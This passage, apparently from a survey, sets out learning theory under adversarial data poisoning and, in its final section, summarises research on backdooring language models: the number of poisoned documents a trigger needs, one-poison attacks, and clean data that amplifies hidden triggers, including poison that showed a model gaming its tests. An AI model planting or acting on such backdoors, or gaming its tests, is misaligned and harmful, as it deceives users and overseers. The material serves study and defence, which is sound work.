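The upper bound must hold for every class of VC dimension d, not only for d separate coins. For one coin, the majority of about 1/η random tosses was good enough, and the obvious generalization is to train an ordinary agnostic learner on a small random subsample.

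This gives some protection. The union bound that gave a loss of order η^(1/3) on one coin now gives (dη)^(1/3). For dη = 0.000001, that is 0.01, ten times the desired √(dη).

The majority vote did better because one altered toss rarely changes it. The definition of PAC learning doesn't require this stability, and some learners return a completely different rule after a single change. Chornomaz and colleagues found no natural learner for general classes that is as stable as a majority vote, so they used exponential weights to create that stability.

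For a finite class of m rules, exponential weights reduce the loss to order √(η ln m). This bound is infinite for an infinite class, even one as simple as intervals on a line, which has VC dimension 2. The learner therefore needs a finite list of rules that represents the whole class well.

### A cover that the adversary rarely touches

An ε-cover is a subset of the class such that every rule in the class agrees with some rule in the subset on all but a fraction ε of the distribution. Replacing the class with an ε-cover raises OPT by at most ε.

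The learner can build a cover from a random set T of k training points, ignoring their labels. It groups all rules that label T the same way and keeps one rule from each group. With intervals and 99 random points between 0 and 1, there are 4,951 groups. Intervals in the same group start in the same gap between neighboring points and end in the same gap, so two of them typically differ on about 2 percent of the line, and on about 10 percent at most.

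For any class of VC dimension d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of groups to (ek/d)^d when k > d + 1. The logarithm of this bound, d·ln(ek/d), replaces ln m, and d replaces the number of rules as the measure of the class's size.

In *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data*, Alon, Bassily and Moran (2019) showed that about d/ε points are enough for T, up to a logarithmic factor. Estimating the distance between every two rules to within ε would take about d/ε² points, but the learner only has to detect that two rules disagree when their distance is larger than ε. If two rules disagree on a region of probability at least ε, a random point misses that region with probability at most 1 − ε, so k independent points all miss it with probability at most e^(−εk). A standard VC argument extends this to all pairs of rules at once.

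Whether the method works depends on the difference between d/ε and d/ε². The target accuracy is ε = √(dη), and the adversary may have altered any point in T.

| Points used for the cover | With ε = √(dη) | For d = 10, η = 0.001 | Expected altered points in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/ε² | 1/η | 1,000 | 1 |
| d/ε | √(d/η) | 100 | 0.1 |

A cover from 1,000 points would usually contain an altered point, which would let the adversary influence which rules are on the list. With 100 points, the cover contains an altered point in at most about one game in ten, and the resulting loss is of order √(dη), which the learner can tolerate.

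Alon and colleagues instead studied learning from a mixture of private records, which need protection, and public ones, which do not. Their learner builds the cover from the public points, without needing labels, and then uses the private records to choose a hypothesis from it. A learner under poisoning has no examples that it knows to be safe, so it builds the cover from so few that the adversary probably corrupted none of them.

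### The learner in three steps

Chornomaz and colleagues combine these parts as follows.

1. Split the sample into two halves, and draw √(d/(4η)) random examples from the first half.
2. Build a cover from these examples.
3. Choose a rule from the cover by exponential weights, measuring each rule's loss on the second half.

The second half is not used to build the cover. Relative to that half, the cover is a finite class fixed in advance, so the bounds for finite classes apply.

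For ten coins and η = 0.001, the formula in step 1 gives 50 examples. If the adversary makes all its changes in the first half, it can alter up to 0.2 percent of the examples there. The 50 examples then include an altered one with probability at most 10 percent, which equals √(dη).

The learner is proper, although it chooses its rule at random. This is consistent with Blanc's proof that random mixtures of rules from the class cannot reach the optimal error under untargeted noise, because that result concerns the exact constant and the theorem here concerns only the rate. If the adversary can see the random bits, the learner needs the shared-threshold repair from the one-coin case and is then no longer proper.

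### Stability and differential privacy

Exponential weights are stable on any finite class. For a given test point, let W₁ be the total weight of the rules that predict 1 and W₀ the total weight of the rest. Altering a fraction η of the sample changes each rule's loss by at most η, which multiplies its weight by a factor between e^(−tη) and e^(tη). The ratio W₁/W₀ therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2tη), so the log-odds change by at most 2tη. As with the coin, this changes the probability of predicting 1 by at most tη/2.

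With t = √(ln m/η), the adversary can move the prediction's probability by at most √(η ln m)/2. Chornomaz and colleagues state a bound eight times as large, 4√(η ln m), because they add up the changes in every rule's probability. For 1,000 rules and η = 0.001, t is about 83, and the adversary can move the prediction's probability by at most 0.042.

The same learner is well known in differential privacy, where it is called the exponential mechanism. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. (This ε is a privacy level, not an error.) As Dagan and Feldman describe it, the exponential mechanism picks each rule with probability proportional to

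e^(−εn·loss/2).

This is exponential weights with t = εn/2. Replacing several examples one after another multiplies the factors, a property called group privacy, so after ηn replacements the factor is at most e^(εηn) = e^(2tη).

In the example with 1,000 rules, suppose the sample has 100,000 examples. Then ε is about 0.0017, so no single person's record has a noticeable effect. The adversary's 100 changes together can raise the probability of a rule by at most 18 percent. With more data, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n and individual privacy improves, but protection against poisoning stays the same because the adversary's budget grows with the sample.

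Privacy is also a stricter requirement for threshold rules, which answer 1 beyond some cutoff on a line and have VC dimension 1. Dagan and Feldman point out that no finite sample is enough to learn them if the whole returned rule must be differentially private. The three-step learner can learn them because its cover is not private. Changing one of the few examples used in step 1 can produce a completely different list of rules. This is acceptable under poisoning as long as it is rare, but a private learner would have to guard against it.

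Dagan and Feldman had already used the same combination of a random subset, a cover and the exponential mechanism to limit the effect of any single example on a prediction.

### The theorem and its constants

The final theorem of Chornomaz and colleagues has two parts. If η is below 1/(4d), the three-step learner has an excess error of at most

36√(ηd) · ln(e/(ηd))

on every distribution, for every sample size n of at least 1/η. In the other direction, if η is below 1/d, then for every learner, randomized or not, some distribution allows the adversary to force an excess error of at least

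√(dη)/36.

The lower bound applies once n is at least (6/η)·ln(64/√(dη)), which for the ten coins is about 39,000 examples.

| ηd | Lower bound | √(ηd) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0028 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00028 | 0.01 | 3.7 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000028 | 0.001 | 0.53 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0000028 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |

An error cannot exceed 1, so the upper bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires ηd to be about 0.000004 or less. With d = 10, the adversary could then alter at most about one example in 2.3 million. A learner that ignores the data and guesses has an excess error of at most one half, so the upper bound improves on guessing only when ηd is below about 0.0000009.

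These figures can't be used to decide how much poisoning a real system can tolerate. The theorem establishes how the loss scales. With the same budget, a class with four times the VC dimension loses about twice as much. The constants are loose because they come from a proof designed for simplicity. For the ten coins, direct calculation puts the true optimum between 0.035 and 0.066, while the theorem's bounds are 0.0028 and 20. Most of the 36 comes from the bound on the cover's accuracy.

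### How much of the logarithm is necessary

The two bounds also differ by a factor of ln(e/(ηd)), which is about 15 when ηd is one in a million. This factor arises only when the learner has to replace a larger class with a cover. It is unnecessary for the d coins, because the class of all 2^d labellings is already finite and requires no cover.

A slightly larger subsample removes part of it. Write L for ln(1/(ηd)), and let the learner draw about √(dL/η) examples in step 1. Leaving out constants, the three sources of loss are then equal:

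- The subsample contains an altered example with probability √(dηL).
- The cover misses the best rule by (d/k)·L, which is √(dηL).
- Exponential weights on the cover lose √(η · dL), which is again √(dηL).

The logarithm is now inside the square root, so when ηd is one in a million it contributes a factor of about 4 instead of 15. Dagan and Feldman's bound on the effect of a single example implies the √η rate for one coin, up to a logarithm, and also gives √(dηL) for general classes.

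A factor of √L still separates this from the lower bound. No later paper appears to have removed it or shown that some classes require it.

### More data on a fixed distribution

The lower bound as stated lets the adversary choose a new distribution for each sample size. On clean data, this freedom matters a great deal because the excess error of majority vote on any fixed coin falls much faster than the worst-case rate of 1/√n. The question is whether the loss on a fixed distribution also eventually drops well below √(dη) under poisoning.

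Chornomaz and colleagues show that it need not. Their list of biases depends on dη but not on n or on the learner. With nine possible biases for each of ten coins, there are 9^10 combinations, about 3.5 billion. At every large enough sample size, at least one combination forces the full loss. Because there are only finitely many combinations, at least one must force the full loss at infinitely many sample sizes.

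The result holds at infinitely many sample sizes, but not necessarily at all of them, because a learner could shift the steep part of its curve back and forth as n changes, making each coin hard at some sizes and easy at others. The distribution also depends on the learner, although Chornomaz and colleagues speak of a single fixed one. No distribution is hard for every learner, because some learner always predicts the likelier label on it and so has no excess error. The result rules out a learner whose excess error eventually falls below order √(dη) on every distribution.

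### Comparison with the realizable rate

When a perfect rule exists, the optimal error under targeted poisoning is of order dη. Against untargeted noise, Blanc's optimal errors are of order η, whatever the VC dimension. For d = 10 and η = 0.001, these rates are 0.01 and 0.001 respectively, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Adversary | Perfect rule exists | Order of the loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
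| Does not know the test example | yes | η | 0.001 |
| Knows the test example | yes | dη | 0.01 |
| Knows the test example | no | √(dη) | 0.1 |

The two targeted rates come from different kinds of points. In the realizable setting, the adversary can hide the labels only of points whose probability is about the size of its budget, and these points have a total probability of order dη. When no rule is perfect, a common point can also be vulnerable if its label is nearly a fair coin toss. The adversary can then attack the whole distribution, but with only a modest effect at each point.

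Both targeted rates are the clean rates, d/n and √(d/n), with n replaced by 1/η. Under a corruption budget of η, even a very large dataset is only about as useful as 1/η clean examples. If the adversary can alter one example in a thousand, a billion examples are about as useful as a thousand clean ones.

### When the best rule is nearly perfect

Many real problems lie between these two settings, because even the best rule makes some errors, though few. A bound of √(dη) is no smaller for such a problem than for one whose labels are nearly fair coin tosses. Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, raise the same objection to the standard theory of learning from clean data, where a learner can count as optimal even if its excess error is needlessly large on easy distributions.

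The partition-and-vote learner of Hanneke and colleagues, which is deterministic, already does better in some of these cases. Its error is at most a constant times OPT plus a constant times dη. When OPT is far below √(dη), both terms are smaller than √(dη), ignoring constants, so this learner has the better guarantee. The randomized learner is better when OPT is large.

The d-coin problem suggests the form of a single bound for both cases. Suppose ten nearly fair coins together make up only 2 percent of the distribution, and the rest is one point with a fixed label. OPT is then about 0.01. With η = 0.00002, the adversary can alter 1 percent of the target coin's tosses, as before, so it forces an excess error of at least 0.035 on the coins. Averaged over the whole distribution, this is 0.0007. If the ten coins were the entire distribution, the same budget would force an excess error of about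 0.005.

In general, this construction gives a lower bound of order √(OPT · dη) as long as OPT is at least of order dη. Together with the realizable bound, it means that no learner can guarantee less than order

√(OPT · dη) + dη.

This is the clean rate of Mathiasen and colleagues with n replaced by 1/η. A learner that runs exponential weights separately at each point achieves this rate when the distribution has only d points. No published result appears to achieve it for general classes under targeted poisoning.

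## Which guarantees efficient algorithms can reach

The bounds so far cover the number of examples but not computing time. Hanneke and colleagues and Chornomaz and colleagues set no limit on the learner's running time, and for many classes the optimal learners are too slow for anything but toy problems. Computer scientists call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial in 1/ε and in N, the number of coordinates that describe a point. Servedio also requires that the rule it returns be quick to evaluate, since otherwise all the computation could be left to the prediction step.

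### Why ERM is often intractable

Against untargeted noise, ERM has the lowest error of any deterministic learner, but it can be hard to compute. If a sample is clean, linear programming quickly finds a halfspace that fits every example. If 50 labels out of 1,000 are wrong, there may be no such halfspace, and the learner has to choose which examples to misclassify. There are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 examples from 1,000. Some algorithms avoid checking every choice, but finding the halfspace with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so a method that was always fast would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. Blanc's learner for malicious noise calls an ERM oracle, so it is only as fast as ERM.

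An improper learner might escape this difficulty, because it doesn't have to return a halfspace. Servedio distinguishes results showing that it is hard to find a good rule of a particular form from results showing that prediction itself is hard, which rest on stronger assumptions. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) cites a result of the second kind by Amit Daniely. Under plausible assumptions, even if the noise rate is a tiny constant, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2 − 1/N^c for halfspaces over arbitrary distributions, for some constant c > 0. With 1 percent nasty noise, ERM would have an error of about 2 percent, while an efficient algorithm could guarantee little better than guessing. Efficient learners therefore need either very little noise or some knowledge of how the points are distributed.

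### Very little noise, any distribution

Kearns and Li showed how to make any efficient noise-free learner tolerate a little malicious noise. Suppose the learner needs m = 1,000 examples. If the noise rate is far below 1/m, a sample usually contains no bad examples and the learner works unchanged. At a rate of (ln m)/m, or 0.69 percent, only about one sample in 1,000 is clean. But their method can still efficiently run the learner several thousand times, each time on fresh examples. It then tests all the resulting rules on further examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The test examples are noisy too, so the noise rate must also be well below the target error.

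The gain over doing nothing is a factor of ln m, about 7 here. Since m grows with the number of coordinates, N, the tolerable noise rate shrinks as N grows. In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues knew of only one efficient algorithm for halfspaces over arbitrary distributions. It is also due to Kearns and Li, and its error is of order ηN.

Servedio's smooth boosting (2003) starts from a weak learner, which does only slightly better than guessing, but on every distribution. Boosting runs the weak learner many times, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong, and combines the resulting rules by a vote. Noisy examples are a problem because good rules keep getting them wrong, so their weight keeps growing. Smooth boosting caps the weight of each example at about 1/ε times the average. With ε = 0.1, bad examples that make up 0.1 percent of the sample have at most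 about 1 percent of the weight, so a weak learner that tolerates 1 percent malicious noise is good enough. In general, if the weak learner tolerates noise at rate η, the boosted learner tolerates a rate of order ηε.

### Well-behaved distributions

A learner has to assume something about how the points are distributed to tolerate a constant noise rate in many dimensions. Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio showed in 2008 how to use such an assumption when only the labels are noisy. Their method works for halfspaces when the points follow a Gaussian distribution or are uniform on the corners of a cube, because a low-degree polynomial then approximates any halfspace well on average. The learner solves a linear program to find the low-degree polynomial p with the smallest average |y − p(x)|, where x is a point and y is its label, 1 or −1. It then predicts 1 wherever p exceeds a threshold.

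If the learner drew the threshold at random between −1 and 1, it would mislabel an example with probability at most |y − p(x)|/2. For example, if y = 1 and p(x) = 0.4, the prediction is wrong only when the threshold is above 0.4, which has probability 0.3. The best threshold does at least as well as a random one. Flipping a label changes |y − p(x)| by at most 2, so it adds at most one error. This gives a total error of OPT + ε. The running time is N raised to a power that is polynomial in 1/ε, even for a single halfspace.

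This method fails if the adversary can also move points. A degree-3 polynomial can reach about a billion at a distance of 1,000, so one faraway example can outweigh all the others and pull the regression away from the right polynomial.

Awasthi, Balcan and Long handled malicious noise at a constant rate, in time polynomial in both N and 1/ε, for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. They assumed a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a convex body, with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Their method, localization, starts with a rough boundary and trains only on examples in a band around it, where most of the remaining errors are. Noise at rate 0.001 can make up about 1 percent of the examples in a band that holds 10 percent of the points. Within each band, the learner gives less weight to outliers and minimizes the hinge loss,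 an easily minimized penalty that grows with an example's distance to the wrong side of the boundary. If the error rate inside the band is below some constant, the boundary improves and the learner moves to a narrower band. It can continue until the band's probability is a constant multiple of η, so the final error is of order η.

For Gaussian points, Diakonikolas and colleagues extended this guarantee to nasty noise and to halfspaces in any position. Their learner estimates the target's Chow parameters, which are the averages of the label multiplied by each coordinate or by products of a few coordinates. These parameters determine a halfspace, but a few corrupted points can badly distort the estimates.

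Suppose N is 10,000, each coordinate is a standard Gaussian, and the boundary passes through the origin. The average of label times position is a vector of length 0.80, perpendicular to the boundary. An adversary puts 1 percent of the examples at distance 100 in one direction, all with label 1. This shifts the average by 1.0, more than the length of the true vector. None of these points looks odd by itself, because in 10,000 dimensions an ordinary point is also about 100 from the origin.

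Together, however, they raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 101, and an eigenvalue computation finds the direction. Only about six clean points in ten million lie more than 5 from the mean in any direction, so the learner can remove everything beyond 5 and lose almost no clean data. It repeats this until no direction has too much variance. To keep the variance below 1.1, an adversary can place its points at most about 3.3 from the mean, which shifts the average by only 0.03. For more complicated rules, the filter uses polynomials instead of directions.

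### Iterative filtering

Polynomial regression needs only a polynomial that is close to the target on average, but many researchers believed that this was enough only for label noise. Earlier efficient algorithms with near-optimal error under nasty noise needed sandwiching polynomials, which are two polynomials that are close to each other on average, one never below the target and the other never above it. Such pairs often have a much higher degree. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proved that ordinary approximation is also enough for nasty noise if the learner filters the data before the regression.

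The filter needs a reference sample of clean, unlabelled points. It works as follows.

1. Consider all polynomials up to a chosen degree whose average absolute value on the reference sample is tiny. Remove any training point at which one of them is extremely large.
2. Find the polynomial in this family with the largest total over the remaining training points. If the total is small, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a cutoff that training points exceed at least twice as often as reference points do. Remove the training points beyond it and go back to step 2.

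Step 2 is a convex optimization problem, and every pass removes at least one point, so the filter finishes in polynomial time for a fixed degree. The factor of two in step 3 ensures that at most about half of the removed points are clean.

The target's values are all 1 or −1, so for the polynomial p* that approximates it, p*² − 1 must be close to zero on average. The learner doesn't know p*, so the filter covers every polynomial in the family, including p*² − 1. After filtering, the average of p*² is at most about 1, so the remaining bad points can't have large values of p* or dominate the regression, and each adds at most about one error.

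Counting errors then gives the 2η error bound, which is optimal for deterministic rules. Suppose the adversary replaced 1,000 of 10,000 examples, and the filter removes 600 of the replacements along with at most about 600 clean examples. On the original clean sample, the 400 remaining bad points cause at most about 400 errors. The learner may also be wrong on the 600 clean points that the filter removed and the 1,000 that the adversary removed. The total is at most about 2,000 errors out of 10,000, or 2η, regardless of how many bad points the filter catches.

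When the points are Gaussian and the target is an intersection of k halfspaces, the running time is N raised to a power of about (log k)/ε⁸. An earlier algorithm based on sandwiching needed a power of about k⁶/ε⁴ and guaranteed only an error of 4η + ε. For k = 10, the factor in the exponent that depends on k falls from a million to about 2. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues is faster than either, but its error for these intersections grows like η^(1/11), so an error of 10 percent would require a noise rate of one in a hundred billion, ignoring other factors.

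The best algorithm for label noise has an exponent of about (log k)/ε⁴, so handling nasty noise still takes more computation. At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁸ is 100 million, and nobody could run either algorithm at that accuracy. The theorem also requires the distribution to be known and hypercontractive, meaning that low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their average size. Gaussians and all other log-concave distributions are hypercontractive.

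With a more cautious filter, Klivans and colleagues can handle data in which most examples are bad, as long as the adversary only adds examples. If it adds 1,000 examples to 1,000 clean ones and the best rule in the class makes 150 errors on all 2,000, their learner's error on the clean distribution is at most about 15 percent, as if all 150 errors were on the clean examples. No learner can guarantee less than half of that, because it can't tell which examples are clean. The result again assumes sandwiching polynomials. Some assumption stronger than ordinary approximation is necessary, because monotone functions, whose answer never switches from 1 to −1 when an attribute is turned on, have low-degree approximations but take exponentially many examples to learn under this much contamination.

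### Malicious and nasty noise under a time limit

If running time doesn't matter, ERM learns the same classes under malicious and nasty noise, with errors that differ by at most a factor of two. Blanc and colleagues asked whether the two kinds of noise remain equivalent for efficient learners.

Efficient algorithms can reach these guarantees when the learner has to work for every distribution. The earlier conversion from malicious to nasty noise preserves efficiency, and so does the random subsampling that handles an adversary who sees the sample. But subsampling alone would need far too many examples to make the chance of failure extremely small. The usual remedy is to test several rules on held-out examples, which is unreliable under nasty noise.

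Blanc and colleagues shuffle the sample, split it into k groups, and train one rule on each group. They do no testing and instead follow a randomly chosen rule for each prediction, so the error is the average error of the k rules. The adversary can coordinate its changes across groups, so the errors are not independent, but it still can't make the average much worse than expected.

To see why, suppose k is 10,000 and the original learner is deterministic, with an expected error of at most ε under attack. Suppose also that in one game in a million, the adversary could push the average error above ε + 0.053. If we pick one group at random from each of those games, the distribution of its clean examples differs from that of an ordinary sample by at most 0.026, and the same is true of the number of examples the adversary altered in it. An adversary who faced a single group could therefore imitate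 these attacks and force an expected error above ε, contradicting the original guarantee.

As a result, smooth boosting and Kearns and Li's conversion, which previously had guarantees only for malicious noise, also work for nasty noise at rates of the same order.

The equivalence fails for learners designed for one fixed distribution. Blanc and colleagues prove that for any ratio r, some class can be learned efficiently under malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient algorithm can learn it to even 51 percent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The points are uniformly distributed in both cases. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. This assumption is one of the weakest in cryptography.

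Each rule in their class contains a secret key. On one part of the domain, the labels are the bits of a codeword, mostly 0s, with each bit repeated at many points. On the other part, the labels come from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell apart from coin tosses without the key. A learner that has the codeword can find the key by trying a modest number of possibilities.

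A nasty adversary can turn the few 1s into 0s, so that every codeword looks the same and the learner can't recover the key. A malicious adversary can't remove the 1s. It can add examples that contradict them, but the learner can then see which bits are disputed. An error-correcting code lets the learner list the few codewords that fit the undisputed bits, and the learner uses the labels on the other part of the domain to pick the right one. The gap between the two adversaries is entirely computational, because a learner with unlimited time could try every key.

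### Ignoring contradictory examples

The learner in this construction treats contradictions as evidence of tampering. Many other algorithms ignore them, so adding both (x, 1) and (x, −1) to the sample doesn't change the output. This is true of any algorithm that relies only on sums of the label times some function of x, because the two examples cancel.

For efficient algorithms that ignore contradictions, the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a factor of two, even on a fixed distribution. If a nasty adversary replaces 50 examples, a malicious adversary can produce the same effect with 100, using 50 to contradict and cancel the examples it wants to delete and 50 to insert the new ones. An algorithm of this kind that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can therefore be used to build one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2.

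Blanc and colleagues prove that the factor of two is necessary, again assuming one-way functions exist. Suppose the malicious rate is 0.1, the nasty rate is 0.06, and the part of the domain that encodes the key has probability 0.118. In 10,000 examples, about 1,180 come from this part. A nasty adversary can alter 590 of them to contradict the other 590, which cancels all the information about the key. A malicious adversary controls about 1,000 of the 10,000 examples, but about 1,062 genuine examples from this part remain, so some information about the key survives.

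A majority vote on each bit would lose this trace, because the adversary could win many bits by a margin of one example each and ignore the rest. The learner instead chooses each bit's value at random, favoring the value with more support. As in the coin problem, a small change to the examples then changes the probabilities only slightly.

### Efficient learners against targeted adversaries

Any guarantee against a targeted adversary also holds on clean data, so a learner whose excess error is of order √(dη) on every distribution is an ordinary agnostic learner. Daniely's result therefore implies that, under the same assumptions, no learner for halfspaces can reach this rate on every distribution in time polynomial in d and 1/η.

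The three-step learner of Chornomaz and colleagues is slow because it lists every rule in a cover. For d = 10 and η = 0.001, it draws 50 examples, which can produce a cover of up to about 210 billion rules. Measuring the loss of each rule on 50,000 examples would then take about 10^16 checks, or four months at a billion checks per second. With d = 100 and η = 0.0001, dη and therefore the bound on the excess error stay the same, but the cover may contain 10^113 rules. For any fixed d, the number of rules is polynomial in 1/η, with an exponent of d/2.

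Random prediction does not inherently require much computation. For d separate coins, the class contains 2^d rules, but exponential weights need only the number of heads and tails for each coin.

In the realizable setting, partition and vote is efficient whenever noise-free learning is. Its proof uses only the expected error of the rule trained on each block, so for halfspaces, linear programming can replace the one-inclusion graph algorithm. The error is then of order dη·log(1/(dη)), which is within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. Against an untargeted malicious adversary, Kearns and Li's efficient algorithm has an error of order ηN, which is also of order dη because d = N + 1 for halfspaces. With unlimited time, hiding the test example from the adversary can reduce the error by a factor of order d, but there is no such reduction between these two efficient guarantees.

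When no rule is perfect, a learner can run any efficient agnostic algorithm on a small random subsample, as Gao and colleagues did for vanishing budgets. If the algorithm needs 10,000 examples for an excess error of 0.05, and the adversary can alter one training example in 200,000, the excess error under attack is at most 0.10. For Gaussian points, the agnostic algorithm can be polynomial regression. The number of examples it needs grows quickly as ε shrinks, and the budget it tolerates shrinks by the same factor.

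## How the theory compares with poisoning of real models

In the theorems, the adversary's budget is a fraction of the training sample. For some attacks on language models, though, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter far more than their fraction. The best-known evidence is in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

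The researchers studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a certain phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

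The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but 100 were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so the poisoned fraction fell by a factor of about 22 without weakening the attack. Results were similar for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

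*SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. Backdoors never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, but commonly did with about 1,000 or more.

The effect of other kinds of poisoning does depend on the fraction of examples poisoned. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, made models favour a chosen subject, such as a religion, without any trigger. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 out of 10,000. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text after random poisoning, and found that the damage grows roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction. The exponent changed with model size and training time, and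 is not comparable with the exponent in the coin problem's √η, which describes a targeted attack on the worst coin.

The number of poisoned examples required may also depend on the behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues studied a more complex behaviour that had to survive later clean training (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). The attack's success rate fell from 20 to 1.4 percent when they cut the poisoned share of the text from 0.1 to 0.0005 percent. The total amount of text stayed the same, so the number and fraction of poisoned examples fell together, and their effects can't be separated.

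### Rare triggers and vanishing budgets

As a dataset grows, a fixed number of poisoned documents becomes a vanishing fraction of it, and Gao and colleagues proved that learning remains possible in that case. Their theorem is about learners designed to resist poisoning, whereas Souly and colleagues trained language models in the ordinary way. The theorem also bounds the average error on test examples from the clean distribution. If a trigger never occurs in clean text, inputs containing it have probability zero under that distribution, so a model with a backdoor can still meet the guarantee.

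The number of clean examples that contain the trigger may explain why a constant amount of poison is enough. If one clean document in 10,000 contains it, a dataset of a million documents has about 100 clean documents with the trigger, and a dataset of 100 million has about 10,000. An adversary has to outweigh them, so the amount of poison must grow with the dataset. If no clean document contains the trigger, the adversary only needs enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. The preferences in *Phantom Transfer* appear in answers to ordinary questions. Clean examples compete with the poison there, and the fraction of the dataset that is poisoned matters.

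In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a formula that covers both cases. They conjectured that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict the label of a particular input, then no learner trained on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. This limit grows with N for a common input, whose n is fixed, but stays constant for an input so rare that n grows as fast as N.

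The conjecture has been proved for several tasks, including one with m equally common inputs whose labels are unrelated. A learner there needs on the order of m examples to see the right label, and the adversary needs to change about N/m examples, the number of copies of one input. The formula also agrees with partition and vote in the realizable setting, where reaching error ε takes about d/ε clean examples and the tolerable fraction of corrupted examples is of order ε/d.

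The formula doesn't fit nearly fair coins. For a coin with p = 0.53, a learner needs about 450 clean tosses to identify the likelier side 90 percent of the time. With 10,000 tosses, N/n is about 22, but reversing the majority takes about 300 changes. The two numbers differ by a larger factor as the coin gets closer to fair, because N/n shrinks with the square of |p − 1/2|, while the number of changes shrinks only in proportion to it. The conjecture therefore can't hold with a single constant for all tasks with random labels.

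One poisoned example is enough to plant a backdoor in some models. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* for an attacker who knows general facts about the training, such as the size of the dataset and the range of the inputs, but none of the clean examples. If the clean data have no component in the direction of the poisoned example, a poisoned linear model makes the same predictions on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one, so no test on clean inputs could reveal the backdoor.

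### When clean data strengthen the poison

In the coin problem, clean data dilute a fixed amount of poison. If the adversary can alter 100 tosses of a fair coin, the error of majority vote is close to 1 with 1,001 tosses, 0.74 with 100,001 and 0.53 with ten million.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make poisoning more effective in neural networks. In their main experiment, a language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

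Longer training does not explain this. When trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, the model still never answered in German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists, it did so at most 4 percent of the time. When the total was fixed at 30,000 lists, the model never answered in German if the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and did so most often, 58.7 percent of the time, when 30 percent were poisoned.

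The next table gives the main results from four experiments. In the second, the poisoned examples were bird names that went out of use after the 1830s. In the third, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests when prompted to. In the fourth, they were images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, mislabeled as 7.

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poison only | Mixed with clean data |
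|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Old bird names | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gaming of tests | Harmful or otherwise misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 | Labels other digits 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. In the digit experiment, the clean examples were correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. When the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s were added instead, the rate fell to 6.2 percent.

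Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. Every poisoned list contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the data do not show which of them goes with German. They assume that training favors the explanation that requires the smaller change to the model, which is the task. Clean lists without the name rule out the task and leave the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the model shows a fraction

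L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

of the behaviour on ordinary questions that contain the trigger. Here q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, while a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Unrelated clean data leave it at 0.03.

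The researchers present this as a simplified hypothesis. It does not explain why a second language model learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists alone, or why the effect disappeared when that model was trained with a simpler algorithm. The experiments also used small models and poison that the researchers constructed themselves. In earlier work they cite, clean data weakened the poison. In one case, making a quarter of the data clean nearly eliminated a similar effect.

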